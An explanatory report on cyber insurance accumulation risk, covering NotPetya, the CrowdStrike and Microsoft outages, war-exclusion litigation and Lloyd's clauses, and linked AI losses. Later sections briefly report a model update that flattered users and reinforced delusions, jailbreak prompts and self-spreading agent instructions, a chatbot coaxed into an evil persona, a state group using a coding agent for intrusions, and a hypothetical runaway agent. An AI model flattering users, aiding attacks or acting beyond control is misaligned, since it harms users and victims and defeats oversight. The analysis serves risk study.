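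Most of that silent loss fell on property policies because big manufacturers buy business interruption cover, which replaces income when a factory stops, as part of their property insurance. Insurers had fires and floods in mind, but many of the policies did not specify what had to stop the factory. Property policies also had far higher limits than cyber policies, so a company with a billion-dollar loss had good reason to claim on them. Some property insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions, which led to years of lawsuits. Property policies still carried cyber exposure after the attack. Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) distinguishes cover an insurer never meant to give, which it will contest, from cover it knowingly accepts but forgets to charge for.

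PCS raised its estimate of NotPetya's insured losses from $2.7 billion to $3 billion and then to $3.3 billion. Verisk, which owns PCS, found that FedEx's loss had grown from an initial $300 million to about $1 billion. Early figures for newer events could also rise.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of computers by sending a faulty update to its monitoring software, which runs deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike quickly issued a fix, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. It expected cyber policies to cover 10 to 20 percent of that, according to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*. CyberCube,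 which models cyber losses, put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3 to 10 percent of a year's cyber premiums worldwide.

*Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, explains why insurers covered only a small part of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. It estimates that the faulty update hit less than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. Business interruption cover usually starts only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many firms were running again before it ended. Because there was no break-in, there were almost no costs for forensic investigators, lost data or ransoms. Not every policy covered accidental failures, and some that did had a separate, lower limit for them.

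The strongest candidate for a larger event since then is the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026. A defect in a fix for Microsoft's network gateway servers stopped more than 80 percent of them from responding at the worst point, and most users could not reach their email for almost 24 hours, according to *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026). The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the outage cost employers and users about $7 billion and affected about 420 million people, as CBS News reports in *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). The CrowdStrike figure is lower but covers only the largest American companies, so it is uncertain which event cost more.

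Insurers will probably pay less for the Microsoft outage than for CrowdStrike, even though the Microsoft outage outlasted most waiting periods. CyberCube expects insured losses below $100 million, with a cautious upper bound of $350 million (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m*). *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects higher estimates. According to Lebanon24's Arabic report on the outage, CyberCube's reasons include that firms found other ways to communicate and that few have reported large revenue losses. A firm without email for a day mostly does its work late, and its insurer will want proof that it permanently lost income.

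| Event | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | $60 million |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10 billion | $3.3 billion, about a tenth of it on cyber policies |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone | $300 million to $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | $7 billion | Under $100 million to $1 billion |

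For insurers, NotPetya is still the largest single event. Some big losses since then have barely spread to other policyholders. The 2025 attack that stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks cost about £1.9 billion and was the most damaging cyber event in British history, but Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* does not count 2025 as a year with a true systemic event. An outage at Amazon's cloud business that October, however, reached thousands of companies, and CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million.

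### How bad it could get

Published worst-case estimates are much larger than anything in that table, and they differ from one another by a factor of about fifty. Trout collects seven of them.

| Year | Where | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | World | Insured losses, probable maximum | £20 billion |
| 2015 | United States | Economic losses over five years, chosen scenario | $1,024 billion |
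| 2018 | World, financial sector only | Economic losses, one year in 100 | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | United States | Insured losses, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | United Kingdom | Insured losses, chosen scenarios | £29 billion |
| 2023 | United States | Economic losses over five years, chosen scenario | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | United States | Insured losses, one year in 250 | $30 billion |

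The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The trillion-dollar figures include five years of slower economic growth, most of which no policy would pay for. The figures for insured losses are all between about $20 billion and $40 billion. Trout thinks the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten once they use the same definitions, which seems right.

The estimates also differ in how they treat probability. The 2023 estimate for a one-in-250-year loss comes from a statistical model that ranks events by expected frequency. A chosen scenario, such as an attack on the power grid, has an estimated cost but often no probability, so an insurer must supply one before setting aside capital for it. The British figure is about as large as the American ones, although the British economy is a small fraction of the size of the American economy, so the people who built those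 scenarios must have assumed very different degrees of damage.

A $30 billion loss would be about four times the premiums that American cyber insurers collected in 2023. That is almost exactly the ratio of losses to premiums in the bad year of the 10,000-firm example, though the modellers expect a $30 billion loss once in 250 years instead of once in 50. It would also be about nine times the total insured loss from NotPetya.

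These estimates depend most on the number of firms hit. CrowdStrike's update affected fewer than 1% of insured companies, and Guy Carpenter estimates that it cost insurers $300 million to $1 billion. At the same cost per company, an accident that affected 10% would cost at least $3 billion to $10 billion. An attack would cost more per company because victims would also need investigators, lawyers and data restoration.

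### How insurers kept their losses down

Insurers have dealt with accumulation mainly by offering less cover. Low policy limits keep the worst total within what the insurer can pay, but customers bear any losses above them. The limits do not make linked losses less likely, and in the example they would shrink premiums and bad-year claims by the same proportion. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the modelling firm Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented incidents with the largest cyber insurance claims and found losses of up to 140 times the claims benchmark. Cyberwrite has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for setting limits, and famous incidents are unusually expensive. By contrast, *Cyber insurance is delivering meaningful financial protection* (Willis, 2026) concludes from 5,500 claims that insurance adequately covers more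 than 90 percent of the average first-party loss. Willis, a broker, also has a commercial interest. Both findings could be true, since a policy can cover the average loss well and a catastrophic one badly.

Insurers also pass on much of the risk they do cover. According to Trout and colleagues, about half of all cyber premiums go to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. If the insurer in the example gives a reinsurer half of every premium and the reinsurer pays half of every claim, the insurer's shortfall in the bad year falls from $450 million to $225 million, and the reinsurer bears the rest. The reinsurer can balance cyber losses against its hurricane and earthquake business, where losses come at other times. But it probably reinsures several other cyber insurers, and they will have their bad year when this one does. Reinsurance therefore spreads a shared loss more widely, but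 a reinsurer cannot diversify that loss away by covering more cyber insurers.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might place $100 million in a trust account for three years, and the insurer pays them interest well above the normal rate. If one cyber event costs the insurer more than an agreed amount, called the attachment point (say $300 million), the trust starts to pay the insurer and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back at the end. Insurers set the attachment point high because investors want to bear only rare disasters. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that analysts at Euler ILS, an investment firm, expected the outage to cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, well below the attachment points of existing cyber bonds. Investors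 like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but a cyber disaster big enough to trigger a bond might well lower share prices too.

To set limits and attachment points, insurers need to estimate how many of their customers depend on the same supplier. Modelling firms now map which firms rely on which cloud provider and estimate how much income each would lose per hour of outage. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* says that Moody's used the Amazon outage of 2025 to check its model. According to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*, those three companies have extended a shared model of extreme malware attacks to cover firms that lose income because a supplier has failed. These models are much better than nothing, but a 15-hour outage like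 Amazon's can test only their estimates for milder events. Guy Carpenter found that competing models disagree more about mid-sized events than about the most extreme ones. The closer agreement about extremes may only mean that the modellers share assumptions that no event has yet tested.

### Whether they have really coped

Trout argues that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of both WannaCry and NotPetya, American cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 32.4 percent, lower than in the years before. Their premiums stayed steady until 2019. The CrowdStrike outage did not raise prices much either. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complicated policies, only the worst-hit 5 percent or so had loss ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017.

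NotPetya is weak evidence that the cyber insurance market can withstand losses that hit many policyholders at once, because the market coped partly by virtue of property insurers bearing much of the loss. If 90 percent of the insured loss fell on other kinds of policy, cyber insurers worldwide paid only about $330 million, and the rest never appeared in the cyber loss ratio. Property insurers could absorb $3 billion, which is small compared with the losses from a bad hurricane season, but they had not accounted for it in their premiums.

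The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence, because most of its insured loss fell on cyber policies. It suggests that the contracts worked as intended. Trout concedes most of the sceptics' case when he attributes cyber insurers' profits to careful policy terms, including exclusions and lower limits for catastrophes, as well as to accurate pricing. Insurers have shown that they can stay solvent while covering a small part of a shared loss, and the firms that suffered the outage bore the rest.

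A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. In the example with one bad year in fifty, an insurer has a two in three chance of going twenty years without a bad one, and it would report a loss ratio of about 64 percent throughout. Cyber insurance has roughly twenty years of history. The shock that did upset loss ratios was the ransomware surge, which raised the risk for every firm at once but did not come through a shared supplier.

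Insurers may also face trouble from events too small for catastrophe bonds. Guy Carpenter counted five between May 2023 and its August 2024 report, including the CrowdStrike outage and the attack on the medical payments company Change Healthcare. It called them "Kitty Cats", after "cat", the trade's abbreviation for catastrophe, and thought that together they could add more than 10 points to the industry's loss ratio in a single reinsurance period. Supplier failures have so far been common but cheap. Willis found that incidents that began at a vendor made up 42 percent of ransomware notifications but only 5 percent of ransomware costs.

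Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital*, reports that the research institute of Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, described extreme cyber accumulation as a risk beyond the private sector's capacity. Reinsurers would gain from government support, so their view isn't neutral, but their own money is also at stake.

### Linked losses from AI

Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from an error by a single AI provider, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An insurer can cap a single loss with a policy limit and arrange beforehand to share it with other insurers, but a limit on each policy does not cap the number of claims. Ten thousand claims of $500,000 each would total $5 billion.

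Such an error could spread easily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Many of those products also run on the same three cloud companies, so AI insurers face the outage risk that cyber insurers already model. A model can also cause harm while it is running normally. In 2025 OpenAI updated one of its models to be more agreeable, found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and withdrew the update about a week later. If a similar change made a model give slightly wrong tax or medical advice, every firm that had built a product on it could face claims over advice given in the same week.

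Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only truly new insurability problem among the 55 AI threats they studied. A hurricane starts outside the insured firms, and investors can check its wind speed. A model's error has no agreed measure of severity, which is one reason no catastrophe bonds cover this risk. A bond could pay out when a provider suffers an outage or withdraws a model, but either trigger might bear little relation to what insurers owe. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers an insurer for linked claims from a provider's failure.

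Firms have some protection. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider ready to take over, and that each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Both help a great deal in an outage, which everyone can see, but much less when a model keeps working and gives wrong answers, because nobody switches until someone notices. If the largest provider had an outage, its customers would all switch at once, and the other two might not have the capacity to serve them.

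An insurer can also spread its own customers across providers. Suppose the 10,000 firms in the example were AI users, divided evenly among three providers whose failures were independent. Only a third of the pairs of firms would share a provider, so the average correlation would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0033. The insurer's results would then be about six times as volatile as with independent customers, down from ten times. This helps, but three providers are too few to come close to independence.

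Some flaws affect every provider's models. Researchers have found prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models at once, and have built malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another by copying themselves, as a computer worm does. A flaw in a widely used protocol for connecting agents to other software could expose most agents, whichever model they run on. Backup providers and a customer base spread across providers don't protect an insurer from such flaws. So far, researchers have only demonstrated these attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

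Trout and colleagues think fast patching makes hidden flaws less dangerous for AI than for many older products, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. Asbestos, by contrast, sat in buildings for decades while claims built up. This is a fair point about slow-building losses, but rapid updates caused both the CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages. A provider that can fix every customer's system overnight can break them all just as quickly, unless it releases updates to a few customers first.

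A court ruling could increase losses on many AI policies at once, and engineers could not prevent it. If an appeal court ruled that firms are strictly liable for what their chatbots say, even when they had taken reasonable care, the expected cost of many existing policies would rise on the same day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Insurers can limit their losses by covering only claims made during the policy year and raising prices at renewal, but they would still owe whatever claims arrived before then.

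Losses could also come from agents that affect one another. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other's sales, and agents that buy, sell and negotiate for different companies might fall into similar loops even if each one works as its owner intended. Early cases have been minor. In 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found the posts through its search tool, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than fifty people in the world study failures among multiple agents full time. Insurers therefore have almost no basis for estimating a correlation, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much the difference between a correlation of 0 and one of 0.01 matters.

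The record from cyber insurance is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because much of what kept the CrowdStrike loss small was specific to outages. Waiting periods reduce claims for a firm's own lost income, but not what it owes a customer who followed bad advice from its AI. CrowdStrike's failure was also obvious within minutes, while a subtle error in a model could go unnoticed for months and produce claims for years. For now, AI insurers rely on the same blunt tools as cyber insurers, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclusions for failures at the model provider.

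An insurer of frontier developers would have only a few customers. Even if three developers' losses were independent, the standard deviation of their average loss would be 58 percent of a single developer's, compared with 1 percent for a pool of 10,000 independent firms. If the insurer also covered businesses that use the developers' models, one faulty model could bring claims from its developer and those businesses at the same time.

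## War exclusions after NotPetya

War can cause losses to many policyholders at once. Insurers at Lloyd's began to exclude it from shipping policies in the eighteenth century, according to an expert cited in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey appeal ruling on the NotPetya attack. Insurers price factory cover from peacetime records of fires and accidents, which don't show how many factories an army will destroy, and one campaign can destroy every factory in a region. A New Jersey court gave similar reasons in 1992, when it ruled that insurers need not cover a chemical company's settlement with veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. As in the earlier example of 10,000 firms, the exclusion reduces expected payouts only a little but frees a lot of capital that insurers would otherwise have to hold.

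The wording of war exclusions changed little for decades. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* dates a standard London war clause to 1938, and the phrase "hostile or warlike action" has appeared in policies since the 1950s. After NotPetya spread out of Ukraine, some property insurers cited that phrase to refuse claims. The insurers' case seemed to grow stronger in February 2018, when the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed Russia.

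### Mondelez against Zurich

The snack maker Mondelez said NotPetya had permanently disabled 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops. It claimed $100 million from Zurich American under an all-risk property policy, which covers any cause of loss it does not exclude. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the policy expressly covered damage to data and software from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over $100m cyberhack insurance claim* reports that Zurich at first handled the claim normally and promised a $10 million interim payment.

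On 1 June 2018 Zurich refused to pay Mondelez's NotPetya claim, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, a military force or an agent of either. According to *Insurance in Times of War*, a lecture by an American insurance lawyer, Zurich withdrew its refusal in July, possibly because it had described NotPetya as a ransomware attack in March. It refused again on 9 October and added new defences, and Mondelez sued in Illinois the next day (Masters 2022). Mondelez called applying a war exclusion to malware unprecedented and stressed that Zurich had to prove the exclusion applied, according to Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance*.

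The case reached a jury in October 2022. The jurors were to decide whether the exclusion applied and whether the malware's strikes on Mondelez on 22 and 27 June counted as one event or two, which affected how many times the policy limit was available. The companies announced a settlement on the day the two-week trial was due to close (Wood 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms. Reinsurance News' *Zurich settles NotPetya cyber lawsuit* reports that many insurers had hoped for a precedent. A jury verdict would not have bound other courts, but a ruling on appeal might have.

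### Merck against its property insurers

Merck put its loss from NotPetya at $1.4 billion. The malware infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck had twenty-six all-risk property policies with a combined limit of $1.75 billion after a $150 million deductible. Property Claim Services counted the same amount, $1.75 billion, as Merck's silent cyber loss, so its estimate may overstate what the insurers paid.

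Merck's policies defined physical damage to include the corruption of data and software, and covered income lost when a malicious act stopped the company's computers from working. Like Zurich's policy, they excluded hostile or warlike action by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Merck sued in August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Many insurers settled during the case. By the appeal, eight remained, disputing $699 million, a little under 40 percent of Merck's cover.

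In December 2021 the trial judge ruled that the exclusion did not apply. He relied on its plain meaning and on the fact that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything remotely similar. He also noted that the insurers had kept virtually the same wording for many years, even though both sides knew that cyber attacks, including attacks by governments, were becoming more common. Merck could therefore reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

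Three appeal judges agreed in May 2023. They began with the burden of proof. A policyholder must first show that its loss falls within the policy's basic cover, which is easy under an all-risk policy. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, and New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve any real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya and relied on "hostile", which they argued covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. The judges replied that courts do not give a word in an exclusion its broadest dictionary meaning. They read the exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government as requiring military action, and found that its plain language did not cover a cyber attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers.

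To check this reading, the judges looked at how courts had treated similar exclusions:

| Loss | Did the court treat it as a war loss? |
|---|---|
| A German submarine sinks the liner *Lusitania* and kills a passenger with life insurance | Yes |
| A military flare drifts onto a milk plant near Saigon and burns it down | Yes |
| Two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collide through bad navigation | No |
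| Hijackers destroy an empty Pan Am airliner | No |
| Factional fighting damages a hotel in Beirut | No |

In every case that the courts treated as war, the harm was closely tied to military operations, though the victims did not have to be soldiers. The convoy existed only because of a war, but that connection was too remote. The appeal judges thought NotPetya was also too remote from any military action or objective.

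The appeal court never decided whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya. Merck disputed it, and the trial judge had found no need to settle the point. The appeal judges said the exclusion would not apply whether the attacker was a private actor or a government, so Kroll's report and the allied governments' statements made no difference to the result.

The weakest part of the ruling is its description of NotPetya as a non-military attack. In 2017 Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian army in eastern Ukraine, and many accounts, including TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks*, blame Russian military hackers for NotPetya. If they were responsible, an insurer could compare the attack with the flare that drifted onto the milk plant. The judges did not answer that argument directly. They also declined to say which cyber attacks the exclusion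 would cover, so a court could still apply it to an attack by an army's hackers on a weapons maker in wartime.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the scheduled argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The appellate ruling remains a precedent in New Jersey, and courts elsewhere may follow it but do not have to. Covington, which was Merck's law firm, calls it the leading case on the issue in *Insurance Coverage Strategies for Losses Arising from the Middle East Conflict* (2026).

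### The Lloyd's clauses

Insurers had started to rewrite their exclusions before the courts ruled. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, published four model exclusion clauses for cyber policies in November 2021, eleven days before Merck won at trial. On 16 August 2022, Lloyd's issued a bulletin that made such exclusions compulsory. *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (Clifford Chance, 2023) explains that, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, every standalone cyber policy sold there from 31 March 2023 had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. Policies also had to exclude losses from war and set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state.

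The association revised its clauses in January 2023. The revised clauses define a cyber operation as the use of a computer by a state, or by people it directs or controls, to disrupt a system or to copy, alter or destroy information. The four clauses differ in how they treat these operations.

| Model clause | Operation that is part of a war | Operation that cripples a state | Any other state operation |
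|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to a lower limit, or not at all if the parties leave the limit blank |
| No. 3 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| No. 4 | Excluded | Excluded, except for losses on computers outside the crippled state | Covered |

In the table, "cripples" is shorthand for a longer test. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), the operation must have "a major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clause sets no threshold in people, hours or dollars for a major impact.

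The clauses also address who decides whether a state was responsible. The 2021 version, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, gave most weight to the government of the country where the affected computer was located. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it did not have to pay in the meantime. Nearly eight months passed between NotPetya and the allied statements blaming Russia. NotPetya also reached at least sixty-four countries, so a multinational company could have needed the views of dozens of governments, including Russia's.

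The 2023 version dropped the payment freeze and the priority given to governments' attributions. The insurer and the customer now consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include an official attribution. The insurer still has to prove state responsibility, which in an ordinary civil court means showing that it is more likely than not. Governments rarely publish the intelligence behind their attributions, and the clause does not settle how much weight a court should give an attribution without it. The association also published versions with no paragraph on attribution, such as its *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2023), which leave the question to the general law.

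### Would the new wording have decided NotPetya?

If Merck had claimed under a cyber policy with the 2023 clause No. 1, its insurers would have had to prove only that Russia was behind the attack. The "hostile or warlike" argument that won the case for Merck would have been irrelevant. Under Nos. 2 and 3, the insurers would also have had to show that the attack crippled Ukraine. They would have had a good argument, because it disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices there.

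No. 4 is the most favourable to Merck, because most of its damaged computers were outside Ukraine. But the exception for computers in other countries applies only to operations that cripple a state, not to those carried out as part of a war, which the clause defines as armed conflict involving physical force, declared or not. If the insurers could have proved that NotPetya was part of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, Merck would have lost its cover worldwide. Russia denied that it was fighting there, so a court would have had to rule on that as well as on the attack. The clauses are clearer than the old exclusion, but NotPetya, which prompted them, could still have led to years of litigation under them.

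### Infrastructure exclusions

Many cyber policies also exclude losses from the failure of infrastructure that the customer does not control, such as a power grid, a telephone network or the core of the internet. This exclusion applies regardless of who caused the failure, so the insurer doesn't need to attribute an attack. If state hackers shut down a power grid, the infrastructure exclusion would usually apply to a factory's losses from the outage, but if they wiped the factory's own computers, the insurer would have to rely on the war clause to deny the claim.

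Lloyd's has accepted some clauses that replace the test of significant harm to a state. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, describes the new test, which combines broad damage to infrastructure with a response by force from the state. These events are easier to observe than significant harm. But if a state decided not to retaliate, the exclusion might not apply, and its companies' insurers could face a larger bill.

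### What buyers objected to

Customers' lawyers saw the bulletin as an attempt to widen the old exclusion, and Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) presents it that way. This is right for No. 1, which excludes an attack merely because a government was behind it, something the Merck judges would not do. It is less obviously right for Nos. 3 and 4, which leave espionage and isolated sabotage covered.

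Another objection was that the new wording would create more disputes than it prevented. *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), by the Australian law firm Allens, criticised the wording for leaving key terms undefined. *Lloyd’s Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022), in Today's General Counsel, reported concern about how to establish that a state had backed an attack. Establishing this has, if anything, become harder. TechTarget cites Microsoft's findings that Russia has handed some of its spying to criminal groups and that Chinese state-linked hackers have used ransomware to hide who they are.

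Large companies also worried about gaps between their policies. A company might buy its first $50 million of cover from an American insurer and the next $50 million from Lloyd's. If only the Lloyd's policy excluded state attacks, a $100 million loss from such an attack could be only half insured, even though the company had paid for the full amount. *Moving towards clarity*, by Marsh, one of the largest insurance brokers, says that attacks unrelated to war should not be excluded by accident. Marsh negotiated alternative wording with the reinsurer Munich Re, but Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) uses nearly the same test of "major detrimental impact".

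Lloyd's defended the policy by arguing that state attackers may be trying to disrupt a whole country, so their attacks are more likely to cause losses to many customers at once. From July 2024, it barred its insurers from selling cyber policies without a compliant clause. From January 2025, it also barred a more generous type of clause, which covered war-related attacks on computers outside the warring states. Insurers that want to offer that cover must now do so explicitly, for example in a separate product.

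### The clauses in 2025 and 2026

No court appears to have ruled on any of the model clauses. Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained* says that insurers have rarely invoked war exclusions in cyber policies. This is reassuring for customers, but Lockton is a broker that sells these policies, and no state attack since 2023 has crippled a country where cyber insurance is common.

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel brought a serious test of war exclusions closer. On 11 March 2026 hackers wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical devices with 56,000 employees. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data, according to *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026). The group demanded no ransom. The attack disrupted orders and manufacturing for three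 weeks, according to *Cyberassurance* (DCOD, 2026), a French-language blog post based partly on Wall Street Journal reporting.

If Iran directed Handala to attack Stryker as part of the war, all four model clauses would exclude the loss, including the damage in countries at peace. If Handala only sympathised with Iran, the attack was not a state operation and the insurer would have to rely on the general exclusion for war. Stryker would be at greater risk of losing coverage under the old wording than Merck was, because the attack took place during open fighting and Stryker has a $450 million contract with the US Department of Defense. According to DCOD, Stryker was self-insured, in which case no outside insurer had to decide whether an exclusion applied.

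A recent English ruling could help an insurer that cannot prove who carried out an attack. The owner of the Nord Stream gas pipelines claimed €580 million after saboteurs blew them up in September 2022, but its policy excluded damage "directly or indirectly" caused by war. As Mondaq's *Nord Stream Ruling Broadens The Reach Of War Exclusions* explains, the judge ruled in 2026 that the war in Ukraine only had to be a significant cause of the damage, even if other causes mattered more. The exclusion applied although nobody had established who the saboteurs were and one possible culprit was not a party to the war.

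All four model clauses exclude any loss "directly or indirectly arising from a war", in wording that does not mention cyber operations or attribution. An insurer could argue that the war in Iran was a significant cause of the Stryker attack, regardless of who directed Handala. The customer would answer that this reading makes the separate rules on state cyber operations pointless. The customer has the better argument, because the clauses define war by physical force and deal with cyber operations separately. But the Nord Stream ruling gives insurers some support, at least in England, and is much less favorable to customers than the Merck ruling.

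Insurers have started to sell cover for attacks they had excluded. Insurance Age's *Canopius launches cyber war product to cover against state-sponsored attacks* describes a policy for state attacks that form part of a physical war or significantly affect a country's operations. Buyers then know what they are covered for, but the insurer still has to keep its total exposure small. Insurance Day's *Cyber underwriters remain confident in war exclusions* (2026) reports that underwriters trust the existing wording, but that some experts think the conflict could test the underwriters' assumptions.

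### Three AI cases

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The model's share of the work does not affect how the war exclusion clauses apply, because a state that runs an attack through a commercial model is still using a computer.

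The group was after information, so what a victim could claim depends heavily on its policy. Under No. 1, the victim would lose its cover for investigators, lawyers and notifying customers. Under No. 2, it would be covered up to the lower limit, if the policy had one. Under Nos. 3 and 4, the ordinary cover would continue unless the insurer proved major harm to a state's security, which thefts from government agencies might conceivably cause. The 2021 definition of a cyber operation did not mention copying information, so pure espionage might not have counted as one.

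The insurer in this case would have better evidence than Merck's insurers had if it could get the AI provider's data. The provider can see the accounts that attackers used and the instructions they typed. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let outsiders check its attribution, and an insurer might need a court order to obtain them. The provider may also have a stake in the attribution. If victims sued it for failing to stop the attack, it might want to blame a skilled state group. But if its own cyber policy used No. 1, it could lose its cover by doing so.

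A state might instead steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run its own copy without the developer's safeguards. The theft would count as a cyber operation because the state copied information. Under No. 1, the developer would have no cover for the resulting costs. Under Nos. 3 and 4, the insurer would have to show major harm to a state's security, and it could cite officials who describe the most capable models as vital to national security. The exception in No. 4 for computers outside the harmed state would not help a developer whose servers were inside it.

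Suppose the state then used the stolen model to attack hospitals. The developer could not see how the model was being used, so there would be no account records to help attribute the attack. Uncertainty about who was responsible would help the hospitals' claims, since their insurers must prove that it was a state. If the hospitals sued the developer for guarding the weights badly, the developer's insurer could also invoke the clause, because it excludes liability as well as direct losses. A court might have to decide whether the developer's liability arose from the theft, which harmed no patients, or from the attack on the hospitals.

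Cause and effect would be even harder to trace if someone used the stolen model to help make a pathogen and an epidemic overwhelmed the health service. Stealing the weights was a cyber operation, but making a pathogen is not. A court that followed the narrow approach in Merck would probably think the theft too remote, though one that asked only whether the theft was a significant cause might not.

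None of the four clauses excludes losses caused by an autonomous agent that no state uses, directs or controls. Its actions are neither a war nor a cyber operation as the clauses define one. If the agent disabled a country's payment system, it could do as much damage as the state attacks that insurers exclude, but the war clause would not exclude any of the claims. The insurer would have to rely on an infrastructure exclusion, a policy limit or one of the newer AI exclusions. Turk acknowledges that state-backed attacks are not the only source of systemic cyber risk, but the bulletin's rules deal only with those attacks.

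It may also be hard to tell whether a state is behind an agent's actions. A government could launch an agent and lose control of it, as the makers of NotPetya perhaps lost control of their malware. The insurer would argue that a state had used a computer to cause the damage, while the customer would argue that no state was directing or controlling the agent by the time it reached the customer's systems. A state could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident by a runaway agent, much as NotPetya's makers presented their malware as ransomware.

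### The cost of untested wording

Mondelez waited more than five years for its settlement, and Merck six and a half years for its last one. At 5 percent interest, a payment that arrives six and a half years late is worth about 27 percent less, unless the insurer adds interest. The two companies could survive the delay, but a smaller firm that lost its systems might fail long before a court ruled.

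Uncertainty about whether an exclusion will hold in court also hurts insurers. In the example of 10,000 firms, a shared cause added $500 million of claims in the bad year. Suppose the insurer excludes that cause and its lawyers think the exclusion has an even chance of holding. The expected saving is $250 million, but all the policies use the same clause, so one ruling could decide every claim and leave the insurer owing either the full $500 million or nothing. To be safe, it has to hold nearly as much capital as it would without the exclusion.

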